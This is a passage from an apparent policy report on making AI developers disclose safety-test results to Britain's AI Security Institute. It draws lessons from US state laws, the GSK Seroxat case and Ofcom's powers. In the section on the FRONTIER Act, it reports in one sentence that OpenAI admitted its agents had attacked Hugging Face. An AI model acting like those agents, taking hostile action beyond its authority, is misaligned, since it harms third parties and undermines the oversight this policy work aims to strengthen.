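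The burden on companies would have been small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The order's legal basis was less solid. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible supply-chain and production crises and that Biden had no authority to extend it to AI regulation. The Commerce Department said the government had to know whether AI models were reliable and secure because military suppliers were building AI into aircraft, sensors and cyber defences. It added that the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. The first argument is a good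 reason to ask about reliability, but the second is more strained, because tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons concern public safety more than what the defence industry can produce.

Trump revoked the order with one of his own on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CIO Dive reported that he called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. The revocation left the Commerce Department's rule with no order to implement. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws.

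A British Act would be harder to undo than an executive order, since a new government would need Parliament's agreement to repeal it. The American experience also provides some evidence against the fear that a legal duty would end voluntary cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release in 2024, while Executive Order 14110 was in force and federal policy required large developers to report their own test results. This is only modest evidence about Britain, because the companies owed that duty to their own government and it required little of them.

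### What three states require

The state laws closely resemble one another because New York and Illinois borrowed most of California's definitions. All three apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the main duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
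|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same thresholds as California |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results at each release | The same | The same, and a redacted audit report each year |
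| What they send in confidence | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | The same |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
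| Exempt from public-records law | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, employees' reports | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, employees' reports, unredacted audits and auditors' papers |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, each state shortens the deadline to 24 hours and requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. All three laws use the narrow definition of an incident that Arnold and Llerena criticised.

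California's law sets different disclosure rules for the public and the state. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer that releases a model must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The developer can put these summaries in a system card, so the law mainly made an existing practice mandatory for companies that already published cards. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

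SB 53 covers some models that a British law might miss, because it treats a model as "deployed" once the developer makes it available to any third party, anywhere. If Mythos 5.1 passed the computing threshold, Anthropic had to publish a report on it even though only American partners could use it. Lending a model to someone primarily for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can give AISI early access without having to publish a report. Models that never leave the company are covered by the confidential summaries of internal use. Late amendments to the bill made these summaries confidential instead of public and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

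Nothing in SB 53 lets a Californian official ask for the tests behind a summary. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the unredacted text for five years but does not have to show it to anyone. The Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit. The $1 million penalty is also small. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, it is 0.005% of a year's revenue, whereas the EU can fine a developer 3%. A developer below the revenue threshold must still report incidents but faces no civil penalty under the Act if it fails to.

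Amendments made in March 2026 aligned New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators that they would amend it. The firm described the financial regulator's new rule-making authority as broad, so New York may eventually require more than summaries. Large developers must pay for the office that oversees them and name three people to whom officials can send questions.

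Two details in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, are useful for British drafters. First, the 72 hours can start when a developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion. Second, the office may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". This wording is arguably wide enough to include AISI, though its drafters probably had American agencies in mind. California's law names only American recipients for its incident reports. The New York clause that exempts internal-use summaries from public-records requests cites the wrong section of the Act.

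Illinois went further by requiring an annual independent audit of large developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) called this a significant step beyond the other two states, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described it as part of a shift from developers' own accounts to verification. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text does not require them.

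Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read the documents on its premises. The auditor's report states whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and its own safety framework, explains any material departures, assesses the developer's internal controls, and describes the methods and information used. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send the same version to the state.

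Illinois officials therefore learn the auditor's conclusion but don't receive the evidence behind it. The audit also checks whether a company follows its own framework rather than whether its models are dangerous, so a company could get a clean report by following a lax framework. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

### Federal policy in late 2026

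The Trump administration changed its mind about testing in 2026 but did not restore the duty to report results. In May it prepared an order for national security reviews of new models lasting up to 90 days, with more compulsory elements than the one Trump later signed. CPO Magazine reported that he dropped it at the last minute after technology leaders lobbied against it. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily disclose "covered frontier models" to the government before release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not require a licence or prior clearance.

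AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already tests models under voluntary agreements with the major American developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected CAISI to play a meaningful part in the new reviews because it has so much of the government's technical expertise. Developers have a strong reason to volunteer, because the June export order and the White House's reported request about British testers showed that the government has other ways to control who uses their models.

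On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. An external auditor may well read a developer's test results, but that would not give the government access to them.

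The most important pending bill is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. As introduced, it would require every developer above 10²⁶ operations to publish transparency reports and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Unlike the state laws, it would count a loss of control over a model as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Larger developers would also need annual audits, and the very largest, perhaps five companies, would have to be assessed continuously by a licensed verification organisation. The bill would override the three states' rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

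The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, first for 45 days and then for 90, after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. But it would give the Secretary no power to demand documents, including the developer's test records needed to decide whether to suspend a model. The Secretary would have to rely on published reports, incident notices and warnings from the verification organisations. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

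### Raw results, summaries or audits

American rules have taken three approaches to informing officials about a developer's tests, and these can give officials very different pictures of the same tests. Executive Order 14110 required the results themselves. California and New York require summaries, and Illinois adds an auditor who can read the evidence and confirm that the developer complied.

Suppose a developer gives its model 200 hacking tasks. An early version without safeguards completes 60 of them, or 30%. The version for sale completes four, or 2%, because it refuses most of the others. In a public summary, the developer could truthfully write that the model completed 2% of the tasks and stayed below the developer's threshold for serious risk. If the developer's framework required testing only the version for sale, an auditor in Illinois could confirm that the developer had followed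 it. With the records of both versions, AISI would see that the model can do far more than the summary suggests and that the safeguards account for the difference. It could then concentrate on how easily an attacker could remove them.

Summaries and audits suit the bodies that receive them, because an emergency management agency or a financial regulator is unlikely to employ many people who can interpret the transcript of a cyber-attack. AISI's technical staff already interpret such transcripts. A summary would leave out the settings, scoring rules and failed runs that they are unusually well qualified to check, and an audit opinion would replace their judgement with that of an auditor whom the developer had chosen and paid. AISI should therefore receive the raw results, at least for tests of the most dangerous abilities.

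Collecting raw results also has drawbacks. Anthropic's search for breaches covered far more runs than AISI could read closely, and a collection of successful attacks would attract thieves. AISI would do better to request particular records than to receive everything, but it would first need to know what records exist. California's quarterly summaries would help with this. If developers regularly gave AISI a short list of the models they had tested, including those they use only internally, with the subjects and main results of each test, AISI could choose which records to request. The American companies covered by SB 53 already summarise the risks of internal use for California, so they have done some of this work. The EU's model report could serve the same purpose for released models.

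AISI cannot tell from documents alone whether a developer has left some out, such as records of failed runs. An auditor with access to the company's systems could compare the records the company sent with the logs of what it ran. A British Act would have to explicitly require this check, because auditors in Illinois assess whether the developer followed its framework and the law. Competent auditors may also be scarce at first, if California's committee was right to think the industry needed until 2030.

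An auditor could be most valuable if Washington objected to sending transcripts abroad. An American firm could read them at the developer's offices, under restrictions like those in Illinois, and send AISI answers to specific questions, such as how many runs succeeded and whether the testers had excluded any. AISI would still be relying on the auditor's reading, and American officials might object to the answers too. But it would have a check on the developer's figures without any working attack method leaving the United States.

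## Medicines regulation and the duty to hand over trial results

British medicines law already gives one regulator much of the power that AISI lacks. A drug company cannot normally sell a new medicine until it has shown its trial results to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and it must keep reporting what it learns for as long as it holds the licence. Drug companies run or pay for most of these trials, so the MHRA has to judge a product largely on its maker's evidence, as AISI would with developers' test results. The law was weaker until 2008, when an attempt to prosecute GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over its antidepressant paroxetine failed. A law on AI could easily repeat the gaps that the case exposed.

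### What companies must tell the MHRA

To get a marketing authorisation, the licence to sell a medicine, a company must submit reports of its laboratory work, animal studies and human trials, including unfavourable results and trials it abandoned. An applicant that leaves out information relevant to the medicine's safety, quality or efficacy commits an offence. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* (2012) apply the same rule to companies that want a licence for parallel imports, which are foreign versions of medicines already on sale in Britain.

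Once a company has its licence, regulation 75 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* requires it to report any new information that might require a change to the licence. This includes "positive and negative results" of trials for every illness and group of patients, whether or not the licence covers them. The company must also report restrictions imposed by other countries and data on use outside the licence. It must do all this "as soon as is reasonably practicable" after it learns of the information. The MHRA can also send the company a written notice requiring specified information to show that the medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks, and can set a deadline in the notice. A power over AI test results would likewise benefit from combining an automatic duty to report with a power to require specified information by notice.

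A licence holder that breaches either duty commits an offence. The maximum penalty under *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* is two years in prison, a fine, or both. These powers legally belong to ministers, and the MHRA, an executive agency of the health department, exercises them on ministers' behalf. Parliament could make the same arrangement for AISI.

### What GSK's trials found

GSK sold paroxetine in Britain as Seroxat. On the British label, the company wrote that it did not recommend the drug for children because its safety and effectiveness for them had not been established. But doctors may prescribe a medicine outside its licence, and the MHRA estimated that 7,000 to 8,000 people under 18 were taking Seroxat, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *No joy for MHRA but tighter rules for pharma following Seroxat probe* (2008).

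Between 1994 and 2002 GSK ran nine trials of the drug in under-18s, most of them in the United States. The two earliest, in children with depression, clearly showed that it did not work, according to a Guardian article reposted by PLG Group. When GSK combined the data from all nine trials, it found that patients on the drug were more likely than those on placebo to think about or attempt suicide, although no patient in the trials killed themselves.

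The MHRA learned of the suicide risk unexpectedly, at a meeting with GSK in May 2003. The company had put the analysis in a briefing document about its plan to apply for a licence to treat children with Seroxat. According to Outsourcing-Pharma, the MHRA objected that such applications take time to prepare and that its drug-safety staff do not routinely read them. The MHRA examined the full data later that month, and in June it wrote to doctors advising them not to treat depressed under-18s with the drug.

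The length of GSK's delay depends on which result is considered. GSK said that it had the combined report from October 2002 and was still analysing it in early 2003, so about seven months passed before it told the MHRA about the suicide risk. According to the legal blog Head of Legal, the MHRA claimed that GSK had known since 1998 that the drug did not work in depressed children. If that is right, the delay for that result was about five years, which also matters because a drug with no benefit is not worth even a small risk.

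On the day the MHRA announced its decision, GSK (2008) denied withholding anything and said it had acted properly in running the trials and then informing regulators when it identified a possible risk. It argued that no single trial showed a meaningful increase in suicidal behaviour and that the increase appeared only when the trial data were combined.

That is statistically plausible. Suppose each of nine trials gives the drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, and suicidal thoughts affect 4% of patients on the drug and 2% of those on the placebo. A typical trial would find four cases against two, a difference that chance often produces. The nine trials together would find 36 against 18, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. This explains how GSK might have missed the suicide risk for years, but not why it kept quiet about the drug's failure to work,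 which the two earliest trials had already shown.

A danger could go unnoticed in AI developers' results in the same way. A company may test several versions of a model on a few dozen tasks each and find nothing alarming in any one test. AISI could combine the results and compare them with other companies' only if it received the individual runs, not just each test's conclusion.

### Why nobody was prosecuted

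The MHRA opened a criminal investigation in October 2003. It took almost four and a half years and was reportedly the largest of its kind in Britain. On 6 March 2008 the public health minister, Dawn Primarolo, told Parliament that government prosecutors saw "no realistic prospect" of a conviction (Hansard's *Written Statements* (2008)). She blamed weaknesses in European law, on which the British rules were based.

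From February 2002, the "qualified person" whom each company had to employ to oversee drug safety committed an offence if they failed to give the MHRA information relevant to a medicine's risks and benefits. But European law defined the safety studies that companies had to report as those carried out within the terms of a medicine's licence. It also described the purpose of monitoring as finding harm "under normal conditions of use", which the MHRA's lawyers took to mean use that the licence allowed. On that reading, GSK had no clear duty to report trials in children, because the medicine's licence did not cover children.

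Another rule had made it a crime not to report adverse events in clinical trials, but only from 2004 and only for trials in the European Economic Area. Most of GSK's trials had taken place in America.

The blog Head of Legal argued that the MHRA's lawyers were far too cautious. It pointed out that European law required companies to report "any other information" relevant to risks and benefits, as well as safety studies. It also argued that the MHRA's reading led to absurd results. If thousands of children came to harm while taking a drug outside its licence, the regulator would surely have the power to act, so the harm must count as occurring under "normal conditions of use". The blog also doubted that the licence had excluded children, since "not recommended" is weaker than "not authorised".

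*Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data* (Jackson, 2009) also criticised the decision, and described an assumed duty of candour between drug companies and their regulator. Head of Legal's reading seems more natural, since the law was meant to protect public health. But the prosecutors' caution is understandable, because they would have had to persuade a criminal court, which tends to resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused.

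GSK staff also refused to attend interviews under caution. The MHRA explained, in a freedom of information reply published by the campaigner Fiddaman (2008), that it could have had suspects arrested but could not have made them answer questions. It saw nothing to gain from arrests because the suspects' solicitors had already indicated that their clients would stay silent. An AI law should therefore rely on company records rather than on interviews with staff after something has gone wrong. AISI is more likely to get those records, and to get them while they are still useful, if it can demand them before anyone is a suspect.

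After the decision, Kent Woods, the MHRA's chief executive, wrote to GSK that he would have thought it self-evident that a company should promptly tell the regulator about such results. He concluded that this moral responsibility "now needs to be insisted upon by the unambiguous force of the law".

### How the law changed

EU amendments that took effect in October 2005 had already clarified that companies had to report relevant safety information from trials outside a medicine's normal conditions of use, and British law required them to do so promptly. The MHRA wanted the law to remove all remaining doubt.

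In December 2008 the government made *The Medicines for Human Use (Marketing Authorisations Etc.) Amendment Regulations 2008*. They specified that a company's reporting duty includes information from countries outside the European Economic Area, from use outside the terms of the licence, and from clinical trials. This closed both gaps that had protected GSK. Regulation 75 now serves the same purpose.

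The 2008 regulations also enforced new European rules on children's medicines. A licence holder that sponsored a study in children had to submit the results within six months of the end of the trial. A company that knew of an older study in children, one that had ended by 25 January 2007, had until 29 June 2009 to hand it over. If the six-month rule had applied in the 1990s, and if the MHRA is right about what GSK knew in 1998, the agency would have learned by mid-1999 that paroxetine did not work in depressed children, almost four years earlier than it did.

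A British AI law could fail in the same ways as the old medicines law. If it required developers to disclose only tests of a model's "intended use", a company could argue that the duty excludes tests of whether its model can help to build biological weapons, because developers forbid their customers to do that. AISI would want those results most. A duty that covered only tests carried out in Britain would miss nearly all tests, because the main developers work in California. The Act should therefore cover every test of a listed danger, wherever it took place and whatever the developer's terms of use allow. It could also require developers to disclose the results of earlier tests on models still in use.

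The government fixed the medicines law within nine months of dropping the case because ministers could amend the details by regulation. An AI Act would need a similar power, since its drafters will probably not anticipate every loophole.

### What outside scientists found

A regulator may still miss something in the results it receives, and other experts can check its judgement only if they can see the evidence. In 2001 a journal article on one of GSK's paroxetine trials, Study 329, described the drug as generally well tolerated and effective in adolescents. An international team later reanalysed the trial for The BMJ, using data that became available after legal challenges. It found the drug neither safe nor effective in teenagers, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data*.

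The MHRA had warned doctors against the drug long before the reanalysis, so Study 329 mainly shows how far a company's published account can depart from its data. The influenza drug Tamiflu is a better test of whether a regulator's files are enough. European and American regulators held reports on trials by its manufacturer, Roche, from around the time they licensed the drug. Researchers from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, started asking for the full reports in 2009. They received parts from the European Medicines Agency in 2011 and fuller versions from Roche in 2013.

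In their 2014 reanalysis, Tom Jefferson and his Cochrane colleagues found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and caused more nausea and vomiting. They did not find that it kept people out of hospital, which had been one of the main reasons for stockpiling it. By then the British government had spent more than £400 million on its stockpile. But in The Lancet in 2015, Joanna Dobson and colleagues, funded indirectly by Roche, reported fewer hospital admissions among people who took Tamiflu and actually had influenza. They had analysed data on individual patients from Roche's trials.

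The disagreement is a reason to let more than one group of experts see the data. Regulators had licensed Tamiflu lawfully and had probably read its results competently, but they were deciding whether the drug worked well enough to sell, while the government was deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of pounds on it. AISI may likewise read a developer's results with one danger in mind and overlook what they mean for a hospital or a bank. A confidentiality clause that allowed AISI to consult named outside experts would reduce that risk without making the results public.

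### Registering trials and publishing summaries

Medicines law also requires companies to tell the public that a trial exists. Under rules that came into force on 28 April 2026, the sponsor of a British trial of a medicine must register it before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of its approval, whichever is sooner. The sponsor must also publish a summary of the results within 12 months of the end of the trial and offer participants a summary they can understand, according to *Research transparency requirements for clinical trials* by the Health Research Authority, which oversees the approval of medical research in England. For a trial in several countries, the 12 months run from the end of the trial worldwide (Collett, *Clinical trials regulations*, 2026).

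The register must feed into the World Health Organization's international platform, according to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*. A company therefore cannot comply by posting a notice on an obscure page of its own website.

Before April, registering a trial and reporting its results were matters of policy, and failing to do either was not in itself a crime, as Jones Day's *UK Clinical Trials Enter a New Regulatory Era* (2026) noted. Of the British trials that finished in 2023, two thirds either had not published results on a public register within a year or had not told the HRA that they had. Some of these may have published without telling the HRA. Even so, this is a poor compliance record for a voluntary system in an industry used to regulation.

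Registration helps because the sponsor commits itself before it knows the result. If a company registers ten trials and publishes seven results, anyone can see that three are missing. AISI could make the same check if developers gave it a list of their planned tests, which could be kept confidential. Suppose a company told AISI on 1 February that it would test a new model on 200 hacking tasks, with a stated set of tools. If its report in March covered only 150 tasks, AISI would know to ask for the other 50 results. Developers run many small tests every day, so the duty would have to be limited to the formal evaluations they use to decide whether to release a model.

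Deadlines for disclosing AI test results would have to be much shorter than in medicine. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after about three months, so a summary due 12 months after a test would describe a model that few people still used.

### Does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

The most serious economic objection to compulsory disclosure is that a company can avoid having bad results by not looking for them. Steven Shavell, a Harvard legal economist, observed in 1994 that companies have more reason to acquire information when they can keep it to themselves. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell developed this into a model of firms that do not know how harmful their products are but can pay to find out.

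In their model, customers buy less of a product they expect to harm them, so a firm that must disclose its test results loses sales when the results are bad. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers become suspicious when a firm publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding bad results or has never tested, so the firm loses fewer sales by withholding bad results than by disclosing them.

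Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that a firm's profit in millions of pounds is

profit = (10 − h)² / 4

where h is the harm in pounds that customers expect from each unit. The product is equally likely to be harmless (h = 0) or harmful (h = 8), so customers who know nothing expect a harm of 4. If disclosure is voluntary, suppose that 40 firms out of 100 test their products. On average 20 find no harm and announce it. The other 20 keep quiet, along with the 60 that never tested, and the average harm among these 80 silent firms is 5.

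| Disclosure rule | Profit if test finds no harm | Profit if test finds harm | Average profit with a test | Profit without a test | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | £25m | £1m | £13m | £9m | £4m |
| Voluntary | £25m | £6.25m | £15.6m | £6.25m | £9.4m |

If the test costs £6 million, the firm runs it only when disclosure is voluntary. Testing is worth more under the voluntary rule because the firm can hide a bad result, and because customers would be suspicious of its silence if it had not tested.

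Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either rule could be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives customers unfavourable results as well as favourable ones, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more and so produces more favourable results. They also identified two cases in which the objection to compulsory disclosure disappears. If firms must compensate customers for all harm regardless of fault, customers stop caring about the risk, and the two rules have the same effect. If the government could perfectly regulate how much firms test, it should make them disclose. In practice, they noted, regulators know too little to regulate testing well. For example, American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one.

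Their case for voluntary disclosure applies only partly to AI. The benefit they found comes from firms revealing more good news, whereas AISI mainly needs the bad news. In their model, the people at risk are the customers, but a hospital attacked by a criminal using an AI model may never have been a customer of the developer. A buyer who wants help with programming has little reason to abandon an AI model because it is also good at hacking, so disclosure might reduce the developer's sales by less than their model predicts.

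In another respect, their model understates the danger because it treats the harm as fixed, so a test only helps customers decide what to buy. AI developers can often fix the flaws they find, and that benefit is lost if they don't test.

A simpler calculation includes the value of fixing a flaw. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, that a test costs £1 million and always finds the flaw, and that finding it before release saves the developer £15 million in repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer can keep the result to itself, testing is worth:

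0.2 × £15m − £1m = £2m

Now suppose that the developer must disclose any flaw, and that doing so costs it £12 million in delay, bad publicity and dealings with officials. Finding the flaw now saves only £3 million:

0.2 × (£15m − £12m) − £1m = −£0.4m

The developer will not test unless skipping the test would cost it more than £0.4 million.

Licensing gives drug companies a financial reason to run trials. If a drug would earn £50 million and the MHRA will not license it without a trial, skipping the trial costs the company £50 million, so the prospect of having to disclose a bad result hardly affects its decision. The incentive is weaker once a medicine is on sale. GSK did not need its trials in children to keep selling paroxetine to adults. It ran them at least partly because it wanted a licence for children too, and a company that expected bad results might have decided not to run them.

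European law dealt with that problem by combining duties with rewards. The rules on children's medicines that Britain enforced from 2008 offered companies longer protection from competition in return for agreed studies in children. In the example above, a reward worth £0.5 million would make testing worthwhile. AISI could offer its own expert testing, which developers already value, to companies that test thoroughly, though it could not extend a patent.

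Parliament could instead fine developers that do not test. If AISI had a 10% chance of catching a developer that skipped the test, the fine would have to exceed £4 million to deter it. The EU already threatens much larger fines for failing to evaluate a model with systemic risk. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a 1% chance of the maximum fine would cost €6 million on average. Companies that sell in Europe therefore have a strong reason to test those models whatever Britain does.

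Confidentiality reduces the £12 million itself. Suppose that £8 million of it comes from publicity and £4 million from delay and dealings with officials. If the developer discloses the flaw only to AISI, which keeps it secret, testing is worth:

0.2 × (£15m − £4m) − £1m = £1.2m

The developer tests, and would do so whenever disclosure cost it less than £10 million, so confidentiality does not have to be perfect. Even if the result had a 25% chance of leaking, the expected cost of disclosure would be £6 million and the test would still be worth £0.8 million. Nuclear firms also give their regulator information that the public does not see.

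A developer could also run the test and conceal the result. Concealing a flaw saves the £4 million cost of confidential disclosure. If AISI had a 25% chance of discovering the deception, the penalty would have to exceed £16 million to deter it. If disclosure cost £12 million, the penalty would have to exceed £48 million. Confidentiality therefore makes companies more honest as well as more willing to test, and lets Parliament achieve both with smaller fines.

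The figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The objection is strong against a law that requires developers to publish every flaw but not to test, and much weaker against one that combines confidential disclosure with a modest duty to test for a few named dangers.

### Where AI differs from medicines

The biggest difference is that an AI developer does not need a licence. The MHRA can refuse to approve a medicine until it is satisfied with the evidence, so an applicant has a strong reason to answer its questions quickly. AISI would have to rely on penalties, unless Parliament also let officials delay a release, as some British proposals would. Regulation 75 also applies to a company because it holds a licence, so an AI Act would have to define the companies it covers in some other way.

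Scientists have also had decades to agree on how to test a medicine. A trial usually allocates patients to the drug or a placebo at random, and its plan states in advance which outcome matters most and how the researchers will measure it. AI testers have no equivalent standard for deciding whether a model is dangerously good at hacking. They choose their own tasks, tools and scoring rules, and a different choice can multiply the result. Researchers could reach opposite conclusions about paroxetine even from a trial with a written plan, so AISI would need more of the underlying records than the MHRA does, at least until testers agree on common methods.

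New versions cause a further problem. Paroxetine is the same molecule as it was in 1994, so its old trials are still informative. AI models can change within months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. Repeating every test after every update would leave a developer little time for other work, but if it could rely on old tests indefinitely, AISI would receive results for models that had since been replaced.

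Frequent updates can let developers act on test results quickly. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard for every user at once, whereas the MHRA, after warning doctors about paroxetine, depended on thousands of them to change what they prescribed. A test result that reaches AISI within days could therefore prevent harm sooner than a drug trial result can. For each new version, the developer could send AISI a short statement of what had changed, which earlier results it still relied on and why they still applied. It could then repeat only the tests that the change might affect.

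## Ofcom's information notices and companies based abroad

Ofcom, the communications regulator, is a closer parallel to AISI than the MHRA is. Websites do not need a licence, and many that Ofcom regulates have no office, staff or money in Britain. Ofcom has a broad power to require information, and since 2025 both a small American forum and some of the world's largest platforms have resisted it. The platforms lost in court, but the forum has still not complied.

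### What Ofcom can demand

Under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can send a company a notice requiring any information Ofcom needs for its online safety work. The notice must specify the information, why Ofcom wants it, the deadline and the consequences of not complying. The company must make sure its answer is accurate in all material respects. It can withhold legally privileged material, and the demand must be proportionate to how Ofcom will use the information.

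Ofcom can require a company to "obtain or generate" information as well as hand over existing documents, so a company cannot avoid a request by saying it never measured something. Similar wording in an AI law would make it harder for a developer to avoid disclosure by not testing.

Ofcom can also, with at least seven days' notice, require a service to let an authorised person watch remotely, in real time, while its algorithms run or while it carries out a test that Ofcom has specified. For AI, this would fall between disclosure and model access. AISI could have a developer run 50 hacking tasks on the version it planned to release, and watch the settings, the failures and the scoring as they happened. AISI's staff could not explore the model themselves, but they would know if the developer left failed runs out of its results. An American order like the one in June 2026 might forbid even this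 kind of observation.

Ofcom can send a notice to anyone who appears to have the information or to be able to get it. An AI law with the same scope would cover the outside evaluators that developers use. Ofcom can also commission an expert report on a company it suspects of breaking the rules, and the company pays for it. If Ofcom tells the company to appoint the expert, Ofcom must nominate or approve the person, whereas developers in Illinois choose their own auditors.

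During an investigation, Ofcom can make current and former employees answer questions, whereas GSK's staff could stay silent because the MHRA was interviewing them as criminal suspects. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, prosecutors generally cannot use answers given to Ofcom against the person who gave them, except in cases about false statements. Parliament could include the same power and restriction in an AI law if it cared more about learning what had happened than about convicting anyone.

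### Penalties for refusing and for lying

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). The 10% limit is more than three times the EU's maximum percentage for AI developers. The £18 million limit applies to companies with qualifying worldwide revenue below £180 million, and also matters when a company refuses to reveal its revenue.

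Failing to comply with a notice is also a crime, but the only punishment is a fine. Knowingly or recklessly giving false information can lead to two years in prison, as can destroying records or encrypting them to stop Ofcom from reading them. Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager who can ensure that it complies. If the company then commits one of these offences, and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it, the manager commits an offence too.

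A company with something to hide therefore risks less by refusing openly than by lying. It makes sense to penalise lying more heavily, because the regulator at least learns from an open refusal where to look. But this works only if the fine for refusing is large enough to hurt the company financially.

### The 4chan dispute

4chan is an anonymous message board owned by a Delaware company. About 1.4 million of its 20 million monthly visitors are British, according to the law firm Katten's account of the dispute, *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026). Ofcom decided that this audience was large enough to bring the site within the Act.

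On 14 April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for the written assessment, required by the Act, of the risk that users would encounter illegal content. Ofcom had received no reply by 10 June, when it opened an investigation, according to its *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). Six days later it sent a second notice asking about 4chan's worldwide revenue, which helps to determine the maximum fine. Ofcom emailed its *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information under Section 100* (2025), copying the site's advertising, press and business development addresses. 4chan did not supply the revenue information either.

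In August Ofcom provisionally found that 4chan had broken the law. The company could still comply easily, since Ofcom (2025) explained that if it did not hold the information, it only had to explain why. Instead, 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington on 27 August. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated their constitutional rights, including free speech and protection from unreasonable searches. They also argued that demands sent by email had no legal effect, because Ofcom should have used the treaty under which Britain and the United States help each other in legal matters.

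On 13 October Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring the two notices, and it later added the maximum £6,000 in daily penalties. Ofcom declined to say whether 4chan had paid. In March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000 for breaking its main duties, including £450,000 for failing to keep children away from pornography. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reported that when Ofcom renewed its demand for this money, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster.

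The two sets of fines would be a poor example for AI regulation. Ofcom fined 4chan £26,000 for ignoring the notices, about a twentieth of the later fine. A developer facing similar figures would lose less money by withholding a damaging test report than by disclosing it and being fined for what it revealed.

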